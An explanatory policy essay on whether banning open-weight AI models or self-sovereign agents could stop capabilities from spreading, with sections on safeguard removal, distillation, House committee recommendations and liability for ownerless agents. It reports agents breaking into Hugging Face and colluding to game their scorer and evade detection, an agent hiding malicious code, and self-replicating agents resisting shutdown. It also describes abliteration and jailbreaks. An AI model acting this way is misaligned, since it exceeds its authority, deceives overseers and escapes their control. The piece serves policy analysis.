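# Can banning open-weight AI models or self-sovereign agents stop a capability that many countries can develop?

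## What would be banned, and what it would mean for a ban to work

Open-weight AI models and self-sovereign AI agents are two kinds of software that can keep running whatever their makers later decide. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A self-sovereign agent is an AI system that can pay for its own computing and keep running without a human owner. Some governments and researchers want to ban one or the other. Their opponents reply that many countries can develop the same capability, and that a ban would push lawful users and agents toward crime while the capability spread anyway.

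The United States has already faced this problem on a small scale. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released an order telling federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to stop buying them. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order also covers other firms' products built on DeepSeek's technology, but leaves private businesses and individuals free to use them. The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

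DeepSeek had long since put models online for anyone to download. An agency can delete its copy, but the order has no effect on anyone else's. Even a law forbidding every American to use the model would not remove the copies in other countries. Whether such a law would be worth having depends on what exactly it forbids, how else people could get the same ability, and what lawmakers hope to achieve.

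### Weights, fine-tuning and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. That takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity. The trained weights are files, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

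The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a partner, which can refuse requests, log them or suspend accounts. People can run an open-weight model without going through such a service. Most Chinese AI developers now release their models with open weights, and the trend has accelerated since DeepSeek's R1, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

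Publication also lets users change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for far less than the original training cost. A company might fine-tune a model on its own customer-service records, but the same method can remove the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse to help with a cyberattack. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. They put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars of compute. They also note that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without ever disclosing where it came from. So a law that names a model or a company also has to cover modified copies under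 other names. The DHS order formally covers them through its clause on other firms' products, but an agency can comply only if it knows which models its suppliers have used.

An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it plan and act over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. Usually a person or company supplies the accounts and pays for the computing. That sponsor can easily stop the agent by ending the process or canceling the credentials.

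### Self-sovereign agents

A self-sovereign agent would not depend on a sponsor in this way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that acts through digital interfaces without needing ongoing human participation. The paper lists four properties. An agent has operational independence if it can carry out tasks without real-time human oversight, and resource autonomy if it can earn, hold and spend enough to keep going without a fixed sponsor. It has persistence if it can move or copy itself between computing providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and adaptive capability if it can change its own strategies, tools or code when conditions change.

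Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and mark out four levels. A Level 1 agent still depends on its sponsor. At Level 2 it controls its own money, for instance through a cryptocurrency wallet, and breaks even:

*R* ≥ *C*

Here *R* is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and *C* its operating cost over the same period, counting model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. A Level 2 agent still runs on a particular host or account, and whoever controls that can stop it however much money it has. At Level 3 it can rent new machines and copy its keys, instructions and memory to them. Its survival then becomes a race between two rates:

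new copies started per day > copies taken down per day

As long as the inequality holds, shutting down individual copies does not end the agent's lineage. At Level 4, the agent can also modify itself reliably, so it can change tactics when platforms change their defences.

Agents may be close to breaking even. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. These figures are weak evidence because they come from different systems and leave out servers and fees, but the revenue and cost are in the same range.

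In April 2026 Qu and colleagues nevertheless saw no fully self-sovereign agent in existence, and they name four barriers.

- Agents have a poor record on realistic paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of complete freelance projects, leading agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time.
- No good benchmark measures revenue and cost together, so an agent may finish a job and still lose money on it.
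- Small errors made early in a long job build up, because the agent goes on working from its own earlier output.
- Self-modification is unreliable, and an attempted improvement can break something that used to work.

The freelance figure comes from a 2025 benchmark and is a weak guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and regards self-sovereign agents as inevitable, thinks today's frontier models (the most capable that exist) may already have all four properties. Nobody has yet documented an agent that combined them and supported itself for long. The nearest examples are systems such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Most of these depend on a single source of income, usually the launch of a novelty coin, and a change in one platform's rules can cut off that income.

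Other researchers call much the same thing a "sovereign" agent and emphasise where it runs. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), the agent's independence comes from its infrastructure rather than from a policy someone chose. It runs on decentralised computing networks and keeps its cryptographic keys in a sealed part of a chip, where even the person who launched it cannot read them. Such an agent can go bankrupt, but anyone can revive it by sending it money. A court order against the person who launched the agent would achieve nothing, because that person has no means of obeying it.

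A self-sovereign agent can use a model through a paid commercial service, as most agents do now, but the provider can cut it off. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model needs only a machine to run it on. A ban on publishing weights would therefore affect self-sovereign agents too, because more of them would depend on companies that can refuse to serve them.

### Rogue agents and the Hugging Face incident

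A rogue agent acts against the wishes of those responsible for it. People often confuse this with self-sovereignty, and an incident in July 2026 shows the difference. On 11 July, an autonomous AI system attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main online repository for AI models and datasets. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

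Thousands of AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board while trying to score well on an internal test, and broke into Hugging Face in the process, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Even after they had the answers, they kept working together to manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the attack. The researchers do not think that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

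The agents were rogue, because no human had approved any of this, but they were not self-sovereign. As Ball points out in Hyperdimensional, their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, and they did not try to copy themselves or find computing power elsewhere. As a last resort, someone could have unplugged the hardware.

The reverse case is easy to imagine. A programmer launches an agent to earn its keep by writing code for paying clients, then loses interest, and the agent carries on doing exactly that. It is self-sovereign, and it has flouted nobody's wishes. (After the programmer has gone, "rogue" becomes hard to apply at all, since nobody is left who is responsible for the agent. Ball's test at that point is whether it behaves lawfully.)

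Neither ban would have covered the July incident, because a US company was testing its own unpublished models and the agents had an owner. The incident was not isolated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) groups it with two other recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, in which the agents also took actions against real systems without specific authorisation.

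### How a capability spreads

If one company builds a model with a dangerous new capability, others can get it by copying the model, distilling it or training their own independently.

Copying a model requires that its weights be public or stolen. It takes as long as the download and transfers the whole capability at once.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model can be closed, since the method needs only its outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers distilling American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Companies can make their models harder to distill. Anthropic, for example, now prevents users from altering the history of a conversation, which limits how much of a model's reasoning they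 can extract (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

In independent training, a second developer reaches a similar ability without anything from the first, using its own data, published research, and chips it owns or rents. Compute is the obvious chokepoint, meaning a scarce resource that an activity depends on and that a government might be able to control.

A project usually combines these routes. A developer may start from published weights, improve them with distilled answers and finish with its own large training run. Restrictions on two of the routes were having some effect by late 2026. New US rules on access to overseas data centres and OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks on distillation were delaying models such as GLM-5.5 from Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI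 model rollouts* (2026).

### Kinds of ban

"Banning open-weight AI" can mean several different laws, and they act on different routes.

| What the ban forbids | Who must obey | Copying | Distillation | Independent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models above some limit | Developers, data centres | No effect on weights already public | Stops the copycat's training, within the country | Stops it, within the country |
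| Publishing weights | Developers | Stops new releases by developers under that law | Leaves closed services as a source of answers | No effect |
| Hosting weights, or running the model for others | Download sites, cloud companies | Makes copies harder to find and run | Little effect | No effect |
| Business or government use | Firms, agencies | Fewer lawful users; the copies remain | No effect | Less revenue to pay for it |
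| Operating an agent without an owner | Whoever launches, hosts or pays it | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A ban on ownerless agents doesn't affect any of the three routes, because it restricts something people do with a capability rather than the capability itself. Bans on use, such as the DHS order, are similar, and some are even narrower. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a US state's executive order from early 2025 that barred DeepSeek from state-issued devices, state equipment held by contractors and the state's wireless networks. A state employee could still use it on a private phone with a private connection.

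A narrow ban may still have effects beyond what it prohibits. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports experts' view that the DHS order could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. Some officials would rely on such indirect pressure alone. After the rapid rise of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the options under discussion in Washington included procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A later proposal would let companies keep using Chinese models but require them to disclose it on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that these companies would include Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhou found that the United States had no blanket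 ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October 2026.

A blanket ban covers a whole category, whatever a particular model or agent can do or has done. A conditional ban applies only to a model or agent that fails a test or breaks a rule. For example, a government might forbid the publication of all large models, or only of those that prove able to carry out serious cyberattacks. It might outlaw every agent without an owner, or only those that commit crimes. A conditional ban spares harmless cases, but someone has to design and run the test. For an open-weight model, the test has to account for fine-tuning, because even if the model refuses every dangerous request in the laboratory, someone may be able to remove those refusals for a few thousand dollars.

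A ban's reach also depends on who imposes it. A single country can bind its own developers, data centres, hosts and businesses. The United States cannot forbid a company in Hangzhou to publish weights, but China can, and it has been considering something close to that. Its Ministry of Commerce spent a month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International. Such a restriction would prevent the copying of future models more reliably than any American rule on downloads. Developers elsewhere could still use distillation or train models independently unless their own governments joined the ban.

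### What would count as success

People who disagree about bans often have different goals in mind. A ban could prevent a capability from spreading, delay its spread, or reduce the harm that people and agents do with it, and a claim that a ban would achieve any one of these needs its own evidence.

Prevention is the most demanding standard for a ban, because it requires that nobody outside the group the law permits ever gets the capability. That is no longer possible for a model whose weights are already public. For a new model, the ban has to hold on every route to the capability and in every country able to train such a model, and a single failure defeats it. Qu and colleagues apply this standard when they argue that control by governments and cloud companies will not stop self-sovereign agents. They write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is a reasonable argument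 against prevention, but they concede that control can make such agents rarer.

A ban's delay is the time between when others would have gained the capability without it and when they gain it with the ban in place. If that date moves from March to December, the ban has delayed them by nine months. The lag between the leading developer and its followers doesn't measure this delay, because some of that lag would exist without a ban. The reports about GLM-5.5 are evidence of delay because they attribute a later release to particular restrictions, but they do not establish how long the delay will last. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the extra time helps defenders a great deal if they repair the flaws first, but very little if they do nothing.

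Harm has to include the harm a ban itself causes, for example when lawful users lose a cheap tool or when a prohibited agent turns to crime because legal work is closed to it. A ban should also be judged by the particular harm it was meant to prevent. In February 2025 South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers for fear of leaks. In late September and early October 2026 an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks using a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The block may well have kept ministry documents off DeepSeek's servers, but it could not stop an attacker from using the model.

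A count of banned models or agents also does not measure harm. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-sovereign agents could do damage out of proportion to their number, as early botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. If a ban removed nine out of ten such agents but missed the one committing fraud, the fraud would continue despite a 90% drop in prevalence.

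## The case for banning open-weight models

Two arguments support restricting open-weight models, and they lead to different laws. The safety argument applies to any model that is dangerous enough, whether Meta or Moonshot AI publishes it. The national security argument applies to Chinese models in particular, including harmless ones.

The safety argument is that developers cannot recall published weights, users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with the model afterwards. This hardly matters for most uses, but it does matter where defence is slower than attack, because attackers can then exploit a new capability before defenders are ready.

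### No recall

A closed model stays under its developer's control after release. The developer can detect misuse, fix safeguards when someone bypasses them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options.

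Anthropic added a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to its closed model Fable 5 after a report from Amazon described a technique for getting past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If the weights had been public, an attacker could have kept using an old copy without the classifier.

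Zhipu had much less time to change its mind about GLM-5.3. It first gave the model to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, after two weeks of safety evaluation it published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. If a partner had found a serious problem in the third week, Zhipu could have done nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

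Stricter licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence expressly forbade it.

The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. A developer who waits can still publish next month, but one who publishes and then learns of a danger cannot recall the copies. Delay also keeps a useful tool from lawful users, so the argument is strong for a model that may be able to help someone cause a catastrophe and weak for a small model that summarises emails.

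### Removing the safeguards

Users can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it or by a method called abliteration. In abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds the pattern that goes with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it.

According to the summary of the House committees' joint report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), spending an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

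An attacker may not need to spend even that. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports tests of the previous version of the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, where CAISI stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout, so these results are a lower limit on what a determined user could get.

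DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals just as easily, by asking again a few times.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. Their result is still plausible, because CAISI had met no resistance when it asked the earlier version to develop exploits.

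The evidence on biology is weaker. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. MacCarthy says Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test shows that the model was willing to answer, but not that its instructions would work. CAISI's biology test has the same limitation, because it graded how much the model was willing to say and in what detail, not whether the answer was correct. In hacking, testers can run an exploit to check whether it works.

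Those tests show that open models are improving quickly. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that scores how far a model gets from a known flaw to a full working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's testing after its release in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%. In August, Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

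### Nobody watching

AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and user bans require control over access, so nobody can apply them to every copy of a public model. A user can run a copy on a machine with no outside connection. One Chinese military project called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

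Companies can conceal which model even a well-known product is built on, and criminal groups have more reason to do so. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's models, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised it.

Attackers are using these models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers paired automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. In the South Korean bank breaches that autumn, the attacker likewise used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

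The NCSC's findings only partly support a ban. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Open models have evidently lowered the price of an attack. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model was also less capable, though, and extra attempts are of little use on tasks a model can't do. Cheaper attacks harm organisations with poor security, but they are a weaker reason for a ban than a capability against which nobody has a defence.

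### What a delay could buy

Supporters can argue that a ban would be worthwhile even if it delayed the capability by only a few months, because defences take time to build.

In cybersecurity, defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system. AI can make finding flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By September, GLM-5.3, a model with similar capabilities, was available to anyone.

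AISI calls the time open models take to match closed ones "preparation time". It estimated that the best open models in mid-2026 had the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

Defence is even slower in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccine was developed at record speed, but it was authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. If a ban delayed the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, governments could use the time to stock protective equipment and treatments.

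A simple calculation shows when a delay helps. Let *D* be the time defenders need after a capability first appears, and *L* the time before attackers get it. The period of exposure is

*E* = *D* − *L*, or zero if *L* is longer than *D*

Suppose defenders need eight months to fix their systems and an open model arrives after five, leaving them exposed for three months. A ban that delays the open model by two months cuts the exposure to one month. If defenders needed only four months, the same ban would gain them nothing. If they never fix a system, as happens with old hospital equipment, the ban only delays the start of the exposure.

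The ban may also lengthen *D*, since defenders use open models too. AISI lists private hosting as a benefit of open weights, because no data goes back to the model's provider. A bank might use an open model to check code it won't send to an outside company. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Mythos goes only to vetted organisations, so a small software company may have to wait for something like GLM-5.3 before it can search its own products as thoroughly.

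An American ban on publication would not have held back GLM-5.3 by a day, because its developer is Chinese.

### Closed models and the reply

Critics object that people can misuse closed models too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's unpublished models. MacCarthy cites two other cases. AISI reported that an agent using Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and then to hide what it had done. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's misconfiguration, and altered another company's systems. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of closed models whose developers offer it to customers. The NCSC's attackers used resold access to closed models as well as open models.

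Supporters of a ban reply that the owner of a closed model can act on misuse once it is discovered. Anthropic did so when it fixed Fable 5 and, according to Zhou, when it banned tens of thousands of accounts in its campaign against distillation. Resellers can open new accounts, but they have to keep doing so, and each new account gives the company another chance to detect them.

This answers the objection when the problem is a malicious customer. It does not help much when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own laboratory, where the company's plans to publish the weights make no difference. MacCarthy concludes that open and closed models should go through the same safety review. Meta has said it will publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason to exempt that model from the tests its closed predecessor faced.

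### The national-security case against Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party are mainly concerned with who makes the models. Their report of 20 November compares Chinese AI with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

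The committees fear the same dependence on Chinese AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and told the committees that one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months to replace.

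The committees are suspicious of the low prices because of the state backing behind them. They write that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Leading developers run at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds and subsidised compute. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that widespread adoption would give the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing took any further action.

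The third worry is hidden vulnerabilities. The report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company testing a model on ordinary programming tasks would probably miss this. The effect could be deliberate or a side effect of training a model to follow Chinese censorship rules, but the insecure code is a problem for the customer either way.

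The committees' own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei in places. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Beijing could not disable a copy on an American server by cutting off access to later versions, although the copy would gradually fall behind. However, the committees point out that modified models are much harder to trace than a radio on a tower.

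The committees also examined Chinese military procurement. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and the committees note that large American companies use some of the model families the military asks for. This is limited evidence that the models put those companies at risk. An army can download any public model, including an American one, and its choice doesn't make the model more dangerous to a company that uses it.

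### What the House report recommends

The report makes twelve recommendations. Its main proposals, as Bot Mutiny, IANS and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describe them, are these:

- Bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process.
- Bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.
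- Create a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.
- Build an American open-weight AI initiative.

Other chapters call for sharing information about threats, imposing costs on companies that extract capabilities from American models, and working with allies.

The first two items are bans on use, and the second would apply to private companies that run power grids or water systems. None of the twelve is a general ban on businesses using Chinese models, so Airbnb could keep its customer-service assistant.

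The last item on the list conflicts with the safety argument. The two chairmen want the government to buy from American developers of open-weight models and give them access to federal computing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If the programme produced an American model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, criminals could download that one instead. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

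### Who wants what

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the broadest proposal in Congress in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 became popular in the United States. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. Downloading a Chinese model's weights could well count as an import. Even this bill, which Congress has not passed, would not restrict American open-weight models.

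Officials in the Trump administration have talked about punishing Chinese developers for distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction companies it found guilty of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that, as of 18 November, officials had imposed no restrictions or punishments.

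Some people also speculated that the government would add more Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign firms to which exports need a licence. Zhou found no such listings over distillation by mid-October. Zhipu was already on the list, but Americans could still download its GLM-5.3 model, because a listing restricts what a company can buy from the United States but doesn't stop it from giving its models away.

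Other proposals would restrict models based on what they can do. A July 2026 House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). MacCarthy would ban any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety review. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights in tiers, opening a model further only when there is good evidence that they can control the risks.

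| Proposal | What it would restrict | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill | Imports of Chinese AI technology, open or closed | Not passed |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them | Introduced 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill | Defense Department use of models from ten named Chinese companies, and of models derived from them | Not yet law |
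| House committees' report | Federal, contractor and high-risk infrastructure use of Chinese models | Recommendation |
| House "kill switch" bill | Any model the government considers too risky | Not passed |
| MacCarthy | Any model that fails a safety review | Proposal |
| Özcan and colleagues | Full release of weights without evidence of safety | Proposal |

Nobody in the table wants to ban all open-weight models. MacCarthy, who argues for banning the dangerous ones, calls a ban on open models in general a "terrible idea". Özcan and colleagues reject the choice between open and closed, and AISI sets out the risks of open weights but describes the benefits as real. Anthropic warns about GLM-5.3 but does not ask for a blanket ban. The safety argument gives little support for a blanket ban, because it applies only to models with some dangerous ability, and most published models have none.

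American law in December 2026 forbids much less than most of these proposals would. The order on DeepSeek applies to federal civilian agencies. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 keeps DeepSeek off the Pentagon's systems, and several states bar it from government devices. A private company may still download a Chinese model, alter it and sell products built on it. Under federal law, an American developer may also publish the weights of its own model, however capable, without testing it first. The administration runs a voluntary safety review for frontier models, but according to MacCarthy it apparently excludes those with open weights.

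## The case for prohibiting self-sovereign agents

The law usually controls a dangerous machine through the person who owns or operates it. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, a court can order the owner to pay compensation and keep the robot off the street. With a self-sovereign agent, the court may have nobody to give orders to. Supporters of a blanket prohibition think this is reason enough to outlaw such agents before one causes harm.

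### Nobody to answer for the agent

When an ordinary agent makes a mistake, a court can usually identify a defendant. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can handle many such mistakes and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for agents' actions, especially that of the companies that develop the models.

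The gap is wider when the owner has gone. Suppose the code-writing agent whose programmer lost interest delivers a flawed program that exposes a client's customer records. The client could sue the programmer, but he may be untraceable or dead. The agent may have plenty of money in a cryptocurrency wallet, but if no human holds the key, nobody can enforce a judge's order to pay.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) trace this problem to the infrastructure an agent runs on. They describe the technologies that make it possible to build agents no single party can override. One is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). It runs exactly as written, and even the person who deployed it can't change or stop it unless the code allows it. The sealed chips that hide an agent's keys can also hide its model. Some networks also pay strangers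 in tokens to lend out their graphics chips, so an agent's host may not know what the machine is doing.

Everyone involved then has a partial excuse. The designer wrote the code but can't reach the running copy. The volunteer who supplied a machine couldn't see inside it, and the people who bought the agent's tokens funded it without giving it instructions. Hu and Rong call this diffused accountability. Accountability is only partly diffused, because the cables and data centres the agent relies on still belong to companies that answer to national law. Hu and Rong look for ways of holding people accountable that suit this infrastructure, and they don't call for a prohibition.

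One case is Truth Terminal, an agent that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art. It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and its supporters launched a coin whose value peaked at $1 billion on speculation. This is a poor example of missing accountability, since a known person made the agent, a known investor paid it and human supporters issued the coin. A second case, Spore.fun, is more troubling. Agents on this platform can create new agents, and the person who deployed an agent can't shut it down alone. If a second-generation agent cheated someone, the victim would have to trace responsibility back through the agent that created it.

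Supporters of a prohibition also say that punishment doesn't deter software. Software can't be imprisoned, and a fine works only if someone can collect it. But an agent that has to pay for its own computing fails when its income stops, and a capable one could take that into account when it chooses between honest and dishonest work. So penalties could influence an agent if someone can take its money or refuse its business.

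### Copies that outlast the response

Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in late 2008, shows how long removal can take. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group and cut the attackers off by redirecting infected machines to servers that defenders controlled. But in 2010 the group concluded that its effort to clean the machines had failed. About six years after a patch became available, the worm was still on nearly a million machines, although its makers had largely abandoned it years earlier.

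Unlike the Conficker worm, a self-sovereign agent might earn money and invent new tactics by itself, and spend its earnings on new copies. But a capable AI model needs far more computing power than a worm, so fewer computers could run it undetected.

A March 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, introduced in a Just Security article, describes "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. These agents would need to run their own infrastructure, coordinate many copies, acquire money and compute, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve themselves. They might get compute by buying chips from ordinary shops or stealing passwords to cloud accounts.

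Most of the report treats these agents as weapons that somebody controls. An operator could still lose control of one through sabotage, errors that spread from agent to agent, or unintended goals it learned in training. The report considers this unlikely with the earliest systems, because a runaway agent would have to support itself, stick to its own objectives and resist shutdown all at once. It also warns that people may not see it coming when agents become able to sustain themselves.

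The report recommends research into deploying such agents responsibly, particularly by defence and intelligence agencies, and senior approval for the riskiest operations. It doesn't recommend that governments give them up. This is a problem for supporters of a blanket ban, because governments have the money and the motive to build the most capable agents, and may well exempt themselves.

### A lawful agent that changes

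An agent could obey the law for a year and then stop. The abandoned code-writing agent might lose its clients to a cheaper model, and fraud might then be the only work that paid for its servers. A thief could hijack it with instructions hidden in a web page. If it can edit its own instructions, small changes might take it far from its original purpose, with no owner reading the logs. It might also have obeyed the law only because it was too weak to profit from breaking it.

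By then the agent may have savings, a good reputation and copies on several networks. Stopping it will be much harder than it would have been on its first day, which is why supporters want to prohibit it from the start.

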